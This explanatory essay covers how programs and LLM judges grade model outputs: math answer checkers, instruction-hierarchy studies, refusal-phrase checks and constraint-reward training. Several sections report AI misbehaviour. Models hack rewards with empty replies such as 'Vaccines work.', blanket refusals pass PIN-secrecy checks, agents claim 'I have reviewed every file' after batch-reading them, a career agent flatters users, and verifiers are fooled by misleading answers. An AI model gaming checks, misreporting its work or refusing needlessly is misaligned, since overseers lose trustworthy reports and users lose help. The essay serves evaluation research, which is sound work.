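Mathematics benchmarks depend heavily on format matching, since a program has to find the final answer in a long solution and decide whether it equals the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that score answers during training. Evaluators use many of the same programs for benchmarks. On mathematics, the rule-based programs have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, so they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers on average. On general-science questions, recall drops to between 0.35 and 0.58.

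Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They compared three widely used checkers on replies to questions from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o labeled each reply as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people also labeled 1,000 of the replies, and GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa. The labels are therefore good but imperfect, and a precision above 0.99 is about as high as one could confirm with them.

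Units and notation cause some of the wrong rejections. A rule-based checker may not recognize that "180 minutes" equals "3 hours" or that an angle of 0.5π equals 90°. On the hardest of the four collections, recall fell to 0.78. Recall was also lower for stronger models, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the complex questions that only those models can solve.

Gupta and Joshi also report an audit of about 226,000 rejected replies, of which 38.5 percent were correct. That figure is a share of rejected replies, while the recall of 0.86 is a share of correct ones, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and a check with a recall of 0.86 never passes a wrong answer. It rejects 112 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so 36 percent of the rejected answers are correct. If the model improves to 950 right answers and recall stays the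 same, the check rejects 133 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 73 percent of the rejected answers are correct.

A checker's settings matter too. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, for example by adding a period after a fraction. Any checker that rejects such a rewrite is wrong, so the audit needed no human labels. Two configurations of Math-Verify, a library Huang and colleagues also tested, disagreed on 49.9 percent of the rewrites. One configuration looks for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions.

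Some of the disagreement comes from using the plain configuration on forms it isn't meant to handle. About 8,300 of the 31,266 rewrites were in forms, mostly fractions, that Xin treats as outside that configuration's stated scope. Going by the paper's counts, these forms account for about half of the disagreements. The two configurations still disagreed on about a third of the remaining rewrites, which both should handle.

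In the default LaTeX configuration, trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0 percent of the wrongful rejections. The program accepted `\frac{1}{2}`, LaTeX for one half, but rejected it when a period or line break followed. Xin cautions that real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the 49.9 percent figure doesn't predict the difference between two benchmark scores. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the extraction method can move a score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points, which would be enough to reorder many leaderboards.

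### Why the errors are mostly rejections

Format matching tends to fail right answers rather than pass wrong ones. A right answer can fail because the model puts it in an unexpected place or writes it in an unexpected form, and the program fails a reply by default when it can't find or read an answer. A wrong answer passes only if it happens to match the reference, which is unlikely when the answer is a number or a formula. The simplest question-mark test tends to make the opposite error, because one stray question mark is enough for a pass.

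The reference can also be flawed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 16.4 percent of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right, because the reference was incomplete or the program failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

Checks on code reject good code if it has a code fence around it, which breaks the format requirement, and they can accept bad code that happens to pass the tests. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3 percent of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those accepted samples were wrong.

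If another program has to read the output, a check should reject a right answer in the wrong format. Suppose an online shop asks a model to return each order as JSON and passes the reply straight to a parser. If the model writes "Sure, here it is:" before the JSON, the parser raises an error and the order doesn't go through, even though every detail is right. The best check is the shop's own parser, because a stricter one would count failures that never happen in practice and a looser one would miss real failures.

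### Normalizing the text

The easiest remedy is to remove differences that don't matter before comparing answers. An evaluator can strip code fences and final periods, ignore capitals, and convert different spellings of a fraction to one form. In Xin's audit, a checker from the DeepSeek-Math project that normalizes text this way rejected 4.4 percent of the rewrites that changed only whitespace or punctuation, compared with 37.2 percent for Math-Verify's default configuration. But the DeepSeek-Math checker compares text without doing any algebra, and it rejected 35.1 percent of the rewritten square roots, compared with 0.2 percent for Math-Verify.

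Normalization can also erase differences that matter. Another checker in the audit accepts a number if it is within 0.01 percent of the reference. This is useful for rounded decimals, but if the correct count is 10,000, the checker also accepts 10,001. When Xin tested it on answers that were off by one, it rejected all those below 10,000 and accepted all those from 10,000 up. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

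The same program returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the equivalent rewrites, usually because it couldn't parse them. Counting these failures as wrong answers adds false negatives, while dropping the replies leaves the notation that is hardest to parse out of the score. Xin recommends reporting accuracy together with the share of replies that received a verdict.

### Searching the whole reply

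Another remedy is to accept more than one template. If the program finds no "Answer:", it can look for "the answer is", and then for the last capital letter from A to D. This correctly extracts B from "It's Jupiter, so I'd choose B," but it wrongly extracts C from "I'd choose B, not C." A letter picked at random from four options is right a quarter of the time, so a careless search can also produce false positives, which a strict template seldom does.

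When a reply contains more than one answer, the program also has to choose between the first and the last. Chen and colleagues asked the models whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to say "No" first and then work through the steps, sometimes concluding correctly that the number was prime. The researchers counted the opening "No" as the model's answer. A program that took the last answer would have marked those replies correct, but a reader might reasonably say that a reply that contradicts itself doesn't give a clear answer.

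The evaluator can also skip extraction and look for the words of the reference answer anywhere in the reply. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2024) found that exact matching was unreliable because chat models add so much extra information, while simple measures of word overlap correlated highly with human judgments. Such a measure works well when a wrong reply is unlikely to mention the right answer, but it would wrongly pass "The largest planet is Venus, not Jupiter."

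### Asking a model to find the answer

A language model can handle notation that no programmer expected, but it is more likely to accept wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, rejected 10.4 percent of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM verifier, a model that decides whether the answer matches the reference, wrongly rejected 16.2 percent and wrongly accepted 33.6 percent.

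Huang and colleagues got better results by applying the rules first and sending only the rejected replies to a model, which raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98 percent. The combination works because the rules have already accepted most of the right answers, so the model has fewer replies to misjudge. On the rejected replies alone, a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, found 59 percent of the right answers, but about one in five of the replies it accepted was wrong.

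A verifier that does well on ordinary replies may still be easy to fool. For 471 problems, Huang and colleagues wrote deliberately bad answers, such as stray symbols, gibberish and claims that the answer was correct. The table compares three verifiers on two kinds of bad answer and gives their recall on ordinary replies that the rules had rejected.

| Verifier | Recall on rejected replies | Fooled by stray symbols | Fooled by a misleading opening |
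|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59% | 22.7% | 1.5% |
| general-verifier | 86% | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The general-verifier model had the highest recall of the three but was also the easiest to fool with a misleading opening. Huang and colleagues think xVerify was more robust partly because it gives its verdict directly, while the other two write out their reasoning first and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. Ordinary models rarely answer a mathematics question with a single bracket, so this weakness may hardly affect a benchmark score. It matters much more when developers use the verifier's verdict as a training reward.

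These verifiers all judge whether the answer is right. An evaluator can instead have the model only copy out the final answer and let a program do the comparison. The model may still correct the answer while copying it. If a reply says "Jupiter is the largest, so the answer is C", the model should return C, but it may return B if B is the correct option. Requiring the extracted text to appear word for word in the reply would catch some of these corrections.

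### Keeping the two scores apart

With any of these methods, an evaluator can report how often the model followed the format and, separately, how often its answer was right. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) did something similar in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, which tested whether ten models agreed with their own earlier output. A program read the verdicts, so a badly formatted reply could have looked like a disagreement. They checked for malformed replies with a separate program and some manual review, and found that these were rare and didn't explain the results.

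Dropping the unreadable replies and reporting accuracy on the rest can overstate a model's accuracy. The model may fail to follow the format mainly on hard questions, for example because it runs out of space before reaching "Answer:". Someone has to read a sample of the dropped replies to find out how many contain a right answer.

The format can also change the answer itself. In *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, Willison (2024) describes a test by Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding assistant Aider. Gauthier asked models for the same code either in Markdown, the formatting chat models normally use, or inside JSON. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate was 60.5 percent with Markdown and 54.1 percent with JSON, and DeepSeek-Coder V2's fell from 60.6 to 51.1 percent. For an earlier version of GPT-4o, the difference was only 0.4 points. Newer models may handle JSON better, which an evaluator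 can check by running the same questions in both formats.

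## Choosing instructions a program can grade, and the rules left out

In most of the evaluations described so far, someone started with an instruction and then looked for a program to check it. Researchers can also choose an instruction because a program can check it. This suits a narrower question, such as which of two conflicting instructions a model obeys. It becomes a problem when people treat the result as a measure of how well the model follows instructions in general, including those no program can grade.

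### Which of two instructions wins?

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system message, which users don't see. If a user's request conflicts with the system message, the model is supposed to obey the system message. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models from 2024 did so.

Geng and colleagues needed to tell from each reply which of two conflicting instructions the model had followed. If the system message asked for a formal tone and the user wanted a relaxed one, people would have to judge the tone of every reply, and many replies would fall in between. But no reply can be entirely in English and entirely in French, so a language check gives a clear answer. They chose six conflicts of this kind, over the reply's language, capital or lowercase letters, the number of words, the number of sentences, whether two keywords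 appear, and how often the word "like" appears.

They also chose constraints that models usually follow when there is no conflict. Otherwise, a model might break the system message's rule because it was too hard, and the failure wouldn't show whose instructions the model puts first.

The researchers combined the six conflicts with 100 tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. They made two versions of each combination, swapping which of the conflicting instructions went in the system message, for a total of 1,200 test items. In one item, the system message contains an instruction to write at least ten sentences, and the user asks for fewer than five.

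With a single constraint and no conflict, the models complied 74.8 to 90.8 percent of the time. With a conflict, they followed only the system message's constraint in 9.6 to 45.8 percent of replies, averaged over several versions of the prompts. The table gives the results for the short prompts:

| Model | One constraint, no conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with priority stated |
|---|---|---|---|
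| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 75.1% |

For the last column, the researchers labeled the two constraints and added a note to the user's message saying which one took priority. Four of the six models then did almost as well as they had without a conflict. They could evidently follow a stated priority, but they didn't give system messages priority by default.

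When the system message and the user conflict, a model can score low without obeying the user, because its reply may satisfy neither. If one asks for at least 300 words and the other for fewer than 50, a reply of 150 words fails both, and the program can't distinguish a deliberate compromise from a failure. The model also fails both if it asks which instruction to follow, though many people would consider that the best response. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12 percent of its replies. Of these, 47.9 percent followed the system message, 0.7 percent followed the user and 51.4 percent followed neither.

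Such remarks also interfere with the checks. A French reply that opens with "I notice contradictory instructions" breaks the rule that the whole reply must be in French. Geng and colleagues had a language model remove these remarks before the programs graded the rest. The scores therefore depend partly on how accurately that model removed them, especially for Llama 3.1 70B, since a fifth of its replies mentioned the conflict.

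The study shows that these models often ignored a system message about length or language, but not how they would respond to one about safety or tone. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, listing tone, depth of reasoning, safety guidelines, role-play and rules for agents among the constraints they left out because grading them would take human annotators or another language model.

### Training a model on rules with a program for each

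Developers want to train models to prioritize the right instruction, which requires grading far more replies than a study does. In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a dataset for this training. "IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among sources of instructions. OpenAI ranks the system message first, followed by the developer, the user, and finally the output of tools such as web search.

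Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a way of narrowing down the acceptable replies. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that the *i*-th source allows, counting from the highest priority:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, unless no reply is in both sets, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message says "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'" and the user asks for a paragraph on whether Jupiter is larger than Mars. Neither permitted reply is a paragraph, so the model should ignore that part of the request. It should still answer "Yes", which is compatible with everything else the user wants.

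The grading program checks only the higher-priority instruction, which is less than this definition requires, so in this example it would also pass "No". This let Guo and colleagues write and test each program before anyone had written the conflicting message. During training, another model wrote messages meant to make the model being trained break the rule, and the program worked whatever those messages contained.

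OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains the choice of simple, checkable tasks by listing three ways training on the instruction hierarchy can go wrong. A model may fail because the instruction is too complicated, even if it understands the hierarchy. An LLM judge may reward the wrong reply. A model may also learn a shortcut that earns a high reward but is useless in practice, such as refusing harmless requests.

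According to The Decoder, a similar OpenAI project in 2024 relied on LLM judges. Guo and colleagues give an example of such a judge failing. The system message told the model to label the sentiment of each message as "positive", "negative" or "neutral" and to output nothing else. A lower-priority message asked for a capital first letter. The model correctly answered "positive" in lowercase, but the judge scored this as a win for the lower-priority message. A program that compares the reply with the three permitted words can't make this mistake.

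A language model wrote most of the material for each task, including the higher-priority instruction, the grading program and a few sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues ran each program on its samples and kept a task only if the program graded them all correctly. This removed nearly all the tasks in which the program didn't match the instruction. But if the model misinterpreted an instruction, the program and the samples could share the mistake, so they also reviewed the remaining tasks by hand.

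They also made the programs ignore some formatting differences, such as whether JSON has a code fence around it. This isn't right for every task. One of their examples tells the model to output valid JSON without a code fence or other delimiters, so a program that ignored fences would pass a reply that broke the rule.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on the dataset. Its average score on 16 tests of whether it follows the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. They also paid people to try to make the model break its rules. These people succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks before the training and 11.7 percent after.

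Some of the 16 tests resemble the training tasks, but many of the others rely on LLM judges. For instance, the score rose from 84 to 95 percent on conversations where the system message and the user conflict. Training on program-graded rules therefore also helped with rules that a program can't grade.

The training made the model worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent, and its score on a measure of user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions. The grading programs may be partly responsible, since they gave a clumsy reply that followed the rule as much reward as a good one. The researchers had mixed in other tasks, including writing, to limit such losses.

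### Checks for absence

Many of the rules in IH-Challenge forbid something, such as emoji, swearing, competitors' names or a secret PIN. The program then checks that the forbidden text is absent. If the PIN is 4667, the simplest check is:

```
passed = "4667" not in reply
```

In the table, the reader passes a reply if it keeps the PIN secret and also does whatever else the user reasonably asked.

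| The user asks for | Reply | Check | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up PIN for testing | Try 8302. | pass | pass |
| A made-up PIN for testing | I can't help with PINs. | pass | fail |
| A bread recipe | I can't help with that. | pass | fail |
| The secret PIN | It's four, six, six, seven. | pass | fail |
| The sum of 4,000 and 667 | 4667 | fail | pass |

The last two rows show ordinary string-matching errors. Guo and colleagues accept the first in at least one task, where only the exact four-digit sequence counts as revealing the PIN. The second and third rows show a bigger problem. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score because it never reveals the PIN.

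A refusal such as "I can't help with that" passes a check for a forbidden word but fails a check for a required one, because it contains neither. Going by their names, about two thirds of the 19 basic task types in IH-Challenge forbid something, so a model trained on them alone could earn a lot of reward by refusing.

Guo and colleagues countered this with a set of tasks in which refusing counts as failure. In one, the user asks for a made-up PIN in a request that a language model has reworded to sound forbidden. In another, the system message gives the model being tested a password and says it isn't confidential. A program can grade that task by checking that the password is present in the reply, rather than absent.

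To measure the effect of these tasks, the researchers also trained a version of the model without them. Higher is better in every column:

| Training tasks | Keeps the higher-priority rule | Avoids needless refusals | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the over-refusal tasks | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

Someone who looked only at rule-following and safety would choose the second model, which refuses far more harmless requests and is much less helpful. An evaluator can check a test for this problem by grading a file in which every reply is "I can't help with that". If that file scores high, the test needs some tasks that a refusal would fail.

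### Looking for refusal phrases

Some evaluators measure whether a model complied with a request by searching the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". If they find none, they count the reply as compliance. This check wrongly counts "I can't recommend this book enough" as a refusal, and it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases.

OpenAI's announcement of IH-Challenge includes an example of the second error. A developer tells a math tutor not to give away answers, and a user asks for only the solution to an equation. The tutor replies "Let's start by factoring the equation" and asks a question about the next step. This politely declines the user's request, but a search for refusal phrases would count it as compliance.

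Partial answers make the phrase check even less reliable. OpenAI now describes the desired response to some unsafe requests as a refusal combined with a "safe completion", meaning the model declines the harmful part and helps with the rest. If such a reply opens with "I can't help with that part" and continues with a page of useful advice, the phrase check labels the whole reply a refusal. Without that opening sentence, it labels the same advice full compliance. Both labels are wrong, and a model that switches from flat refusals to partial answers could appear much more compliant or no more compliant, depending on its phrasing. Guo and colleagues score safety and helpfulness separately, so a reply can score well on both.

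### A career agent that kept some of its rules

Real system prompts mix rules that a program can check with rules that it can't. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined how a deployed GPT-4o agent handled both kinds. In a randomized trial in 2025, young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking with the agent or by answering nearly the same questions in a survey form. The team ran the trial twice and rewrote the system prompt in between. Nepal and colleagues analyzed all 17,930 messages from the conversations in both runs.

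The table shows how they scored five instructions from the second prompt:

| Instruction | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Replies with at most two sentences | 72% of replies |
| Finish with the scripted ending | Sessions in which the ending appeared | 98% of sessions |
| Don't "automatically validate everything the user says" | Replies containing praise, approval or reassurance | 51.7% of replies |
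| Ask "gently challenging" questions | Replies raising a doubt that the user hadn't raised | 1.2% of replies |
| Summarize occasionally | Replies restating or interpreting what the user had said | 84% of replies |

A program can score the first two rows, but scoring the other three requires understanding the conversation. Two people independently labeled the same 100 replies from the agent. The researchers then tested several language models on the replies where the two people had agreed, and used the best-suited ones to label the rest. For praise, the chosen model agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. That figure is probably a little high, because the test left out the replies on which the two people disagreed.

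Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check from its output, and none of the rules about manner. The evidence is stronger for some rules than for others.

The rule about praise doesn't set a number, and praising people in half of all replies is not the same as validating everything they say. The label also covers brief openers such as "Great", which made up about 40 percent of the praise in the hand-labeled sample. Without them, the figure would be about a third of replies. The timing of the praise is better evidence. The agent praised users in 48 to 57 percent of replies whether they had explored an option, described an obstacle, changed a plan or typed fewer than ten words, and in 67 percent after they committed to something. This looks much like the automatic approval that the prompt was meant to prevent.

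The instruction may still have had some effect. Under the first prompt, which said more mildly not to overdo positive feedback, 84 percent of replies contained praise. The firmer wording could explain the drop to 52 percent, but the participants had also changed, from students to a national sample.

The rule about challenging questions seems to have had no effect. The agent challenged users in 1.1 percent of replies under the first prompt, which didn't ask for it, and in 1.2 percent under the second, which did. The two people agreed least on this label, with a kappa of 0.34. They gave the same answer for about 93 of the 100 replies, but nearly always because both saw no challenge, so the sample used to test the language model contained very few real challenges. Still, even if the model missed three out of every four challenges, the true rate would be under 5 percent.

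An evaluator who graded only the checkable rules would have missed these failures. The agent followed the rules on reply length and the scripted ending 72 and 98 percent of the time, and those figures alone would suggest that it mostly does as it is told.

### Countable rules that the agent broke

Whether a program can check a rule does not fully predict whether models follow it. The first prompt required the agent to ask only one question at a time, but the agent asked for two or more separate answers in 39 percent of its replies. The prompt also required the agent to collect at least 15 responses from the user in each session, but only 7 percent of sessions reached that number. Few of the short sessions can be due to people leaving early, since the agent reached its ending in 97 percent of them.

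Any program could count the responses in a session, but the rule about questions is harder to check. In one of the paper's examples, a single sentence asks what the user plans to do, by what date, and which obstacles could arise. The question-mark test would count these three questions as one because the sentence has only one question mark.

The agent also followed the length limit less often as a session went on. Early in a session, 82 percent of its replies had at most two sentences, but after the fifteenth turn only 62 percent did. A test of single prompts, such as IFEval, would miss this decline.

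The choice of rules matters even among those a program can count. For the agent with the first prompt, an evaluator would have reported 97 percent compliance by grading only the ending, but 7 percent by grading only the number of responses. Since compliance with one countable rule reveals so little about compliance with another, it is unlikely to be a good guide to compliance with rules about manner.

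Keeping a rule doesn't guarantee a good result either. Both prompts told the agent to have people settle on a goal or a next step, and it did, usually asking again when someone hesitated. In the second study, participants who received more of these requests ended up with more doubts about their career plans. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because hesitant people received more requests. But these requests were the only one of the agent's behaviors that they could link to a worse outcome, and they detected no harm from the praise that broke the rules.

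### Instructions about how to do the work

A reader can at least find praise in the transcript, but some instructions concern what a model does before it writes its reply. An auditor might tell an agent to open each of fifty files individually. If the agent instead uses a tool to process all fifty at once and then writes "I have reviewed every file", its reply may be identical to that of an agent that followed the instruction.

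Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, calls these process instructions and argues that no reader can reliably check them from the text. The study instead used the log of tool calls, which automatically records each action the agent took. A program can compare the number of files the agent opened individually with the total. This is also a surface check, but of the agent's actions rather than its description of them.

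The main result is that none of the six models opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions, although they usually said they would. In those sessions the framing was just "check these files", so it's unclear how plainly the models had been told to open them one at a time. When the instructions said "do NOT batch read", four of the six models opened 90 to 100 percent of the files individually, while Llama 3.3 70B opened 10 percent that way and GPT-4o none. So the models do differ, but most of them followed the instruction when it was explicit.

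Shin also asked nine people to judge from the text alone whether an agent had followed the procedure. Their agreement was only 0.13 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. People guessing at random would probably have recognized a few, so the raters seem to have been too suspicious as well as poorly informed. Six language models did somewhat better on the same text, averaging 40 to 53 percent accuracy, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing among the three possible labels.

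The paper offers a mathematical proof that the text can't reveal what the agent did. It writes *Y* for the text and *B* for the agent's behavior, and defines the part of the behavior that the text doesn't predict:

D = B − E[B | Y]

Here E[B | Y] is the best prediction of the behavior from the text. The proof assumes that *D* is independent of *Y*, which is nearly the same as assuming its conclusion, that nothing computed from *Y* carries any information about *D*. It also doesn't show how large *D* is. If agents that opened every file tended to mention more details, a reader could use those details to predict the behavior well, and *D* would be small. The language models' results suggest that the text did contain a few such clues.

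The practical argument holds without the proof. A statement that the agent read every file is weak evidence that it did, and the log is much better evidence. But the log shows only that the agent opened a file, not that it used the contents.

Shin found that compliance varied with the type of procedure. Models told to record a reason for each decision did so 97 percent of the time, but those told to mask personal data before analyzing a document did so only 4 percent of the time. Shin's explanation is that training rewards detailed, helpful text, which includes written reasons, while masking the data first adds nothing a rater would see. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, models are most likely to break the instructions that are hardest to check from the text.

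### What a score on the checkable rules leaves open

Suppose a system prompt contains ten equally important rules, a program can check six of them, and the agent follows those six 95 percent of the time. Its overall compliance is 57 percent if it never follows the other four and 97 percent if it always does. The program's score can't narrow this range unless there is some reason to think that compliance with the six rules predicts compliance with the other four.

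Good performance on instructions a program can grade sometimes carries over to those it can't. After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5 Mini also improved on conflicts that no program could grade. Guo and colleagues had kept the tasks simple so that a failure would usually mean the model had put the wrong instruction first. A model that learns to avoid this mistake with emoji and PINs may well avoid it elsewhere. The career agent's failures had no such common cause. A habit of praising people has little to do with the number of sentences in a reply, so a good score on one is almost no evidence about the other.

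An evaluator can at least report which rules the score leaves out and have people or a tested LLM judge grade a sample of replies on those rules. To check process instructions, the evaluator needs the log.

Nepal and colleagues recommend another solution, rewriting vague rules so they are easier to verify. In place of the instruction not to be overly agreeable, they suggest allowing at most one affirming clause per reply, and none in a reply that asks the user for a decision. For challenging questions, they suggest having a second model produce one counterpoint per session and counting how many the user receives. This second suggestion seems promising because it doesn't depend on the first model changing its behavior.

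The new rule about praise is clearer than the old one, but it permits behavior that the old one was meant to prevent. Only about 18 percent of the agent's replies in the second study asked for a decision. An agent that opened every reply that didn't ask for a decision with "Great" would follow the new rule perfectly, yet it would praise people in about 82 percent of its replies, compared with 51.7 percent in the trial.

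## When the check becomes the training reward

Developers who want a model to follow constraints more reliably can train it with the same kind of program that grades it on IFEval or IFBench. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, gives a recipe for applying RLVR to constraints.

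They took requests from a public training set and appended up to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones. They used a list of known conflicts to exclude impossible combinations. A separate program checked each constraint, and the reward for a reply was a weighted sum of the results. With equal weights, this ranks the replies to a prompt by the share of constraints they pass.

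The algorithm, called GRPO, compares each reply with the others the model wrote for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

A reply with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Suppose the prompt is "Explain how vaccines work in under 100 words, without commas" and the model writes four replies:

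| Reply | Under 100 words | No commas | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear explanation in 80 words, with two commas | pass | fail | 0.5 | −1 |
| A clear explanation in 130 words, without commas | fail | pass | 0.5 | −1 |
| A clear explanation in 80 words, without commas | pass | pass | 1 | +1 |
| "Vaccines work." | pass | pass | 1 | +1 |

The reply "Vaccines work." gets the same boost as the only reply that did everything the user asked, while two good explanations become less likely. The empty reply is also easier to write, because a short text has fewer chances to break a rule. If the model drifts toward such replies, it is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

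When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model, its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 percent on IFBench. But its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares replies to ordinary requests with another model's, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The smaller losses in chat quality after IH-Challenge training may have a similar cause.

In one example, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its profit. The response must include at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords, including "interview" five times. An over-optimized model responded by repeating the keywords in bold over and over.

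Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, and nobody could write a good recipe under that rule. It is harder to tell how much of the loss comes from the constraints and how much from neglecting the request.

### High constraint scores and poor answers

Yoon and colleagues looked for this neglect in current frontier models. They ran the models on IFBench and had one LLM judge each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the request. Every model answered well when the prompt contained only the request. Adding a constraint lowered the ratings, most of all for the models with the highest constraint scores, so models that did better on IFBench tended to give worse answers. In an extreme case, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and earned full credit.

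This pattern doesn't show that training on constraints caused the poor answers. One IFBench constraint requires words at a set interval, such as every third word, to be in French, and a model that obeys it has to write a stranger answer than one that ignores it. Comparing the same model before and after training gives better evidence.

Yoon and colleagues made this comparison for three pairs of released models from the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family. Each pair consists of a model before and after reinforcement learning, which included constraint rewards alongside other tasks. In all three pairs, the later model satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well.

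The developers' published scores don't show the problem. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improves over this stage from 28.3 to 41.6 percent on IFBench and from 50.6 to 52.1 on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval consists largely of ordinary requests, so it may miss a habit that appears only when the prompt contains a constraint.

Because the Olmo models were also trained on mathematics, code and chat, Yoon and colleagues ran their own experiment with constraint rewards alone. They used 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints, to train Tülu 3 8B, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B both with and without written reasoning. Averaged over these five settings, the constraint score on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 percent, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with a drop in every setting.

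The constraints themselves can't explain the whole drop in quality. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, and some of that drop may come from following the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both times, which means the untrained model had given better answers while following the same constraints.

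For example, one user asked what a piece of Python code does and said that no word could appear more than five times. The original Qwen3 model explained the code in three sentences, passed the check and got a quality rating of 7. After training, the model replied only "config", which also passed but got a rating of 1. Another user wanted definitions of four musical terms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four terms with the right marks but defined none of them.

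The harm extended to other kinds of instruction. Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on three benchmarks that grade replies against written lists of criteria, including criteria about meaning and usefulness. After constraint training, models scored higher than the original model on only 14 of 45 measures.

### The term the check leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward lacks. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the reply. Then:

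p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of a reply given the whole prompt. On the right, p(c | y, x) is the probability that the reply satisfies the constraints, and p(y | x) is the probability of the same reply if the user had made only the request. The denominator is the same for every reply, so the best reply is the one that maximizes:

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

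The reward uses the checking programs as a proxy for the first term and has no proxy for the second. The response "Vaccines work." does as well as possible on the first term but badly on the second, because a model just asked to explain vaccines would hardly ever stop after two words.

Yoon and colleagues estimated the second term by showing the original model the request without the constraints and averaging the log-probabilities it gave the reply's tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, training on the constraint reward lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the probability of a typical token fell from about 22 percent to 0.3 percent.

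Bayes' rule is exact, but this estimate measures how predictable a reply is, and a predictable reply isn't always a good one. When the researchers simply added a bonus for likelihood, the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its replies grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell to 1.91, even lower than with the constraint reward alone.

### Keeping the likelihood within limits

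Their remedy, CALIF (short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a likelihood that is neither too low nor too high. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, both calculated from the request alone, become the lower and upper limits. If `share` is the share of constraints passed and `likelihood` is the new reply's average log-probability, the reward is:

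```
if likelihood > upper:                       reward = 0
elif likelihood >= lower and share > 0:      reward = share + 0.1
else:                                        reward = share
```

A reply below the lower limit is a less natural answer to the request than the model gave before training, so it gets no bonus. A reply above the upper limit is more predictable than the model's ordinary answer, which suggests repetition, so it gets nothing at all. The bonus is only 0.1, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when every reply in a group passes the same share of constraints, the bonus alone decides which ones become more likely.

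The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning:

| Reward used in training | Constraint score | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
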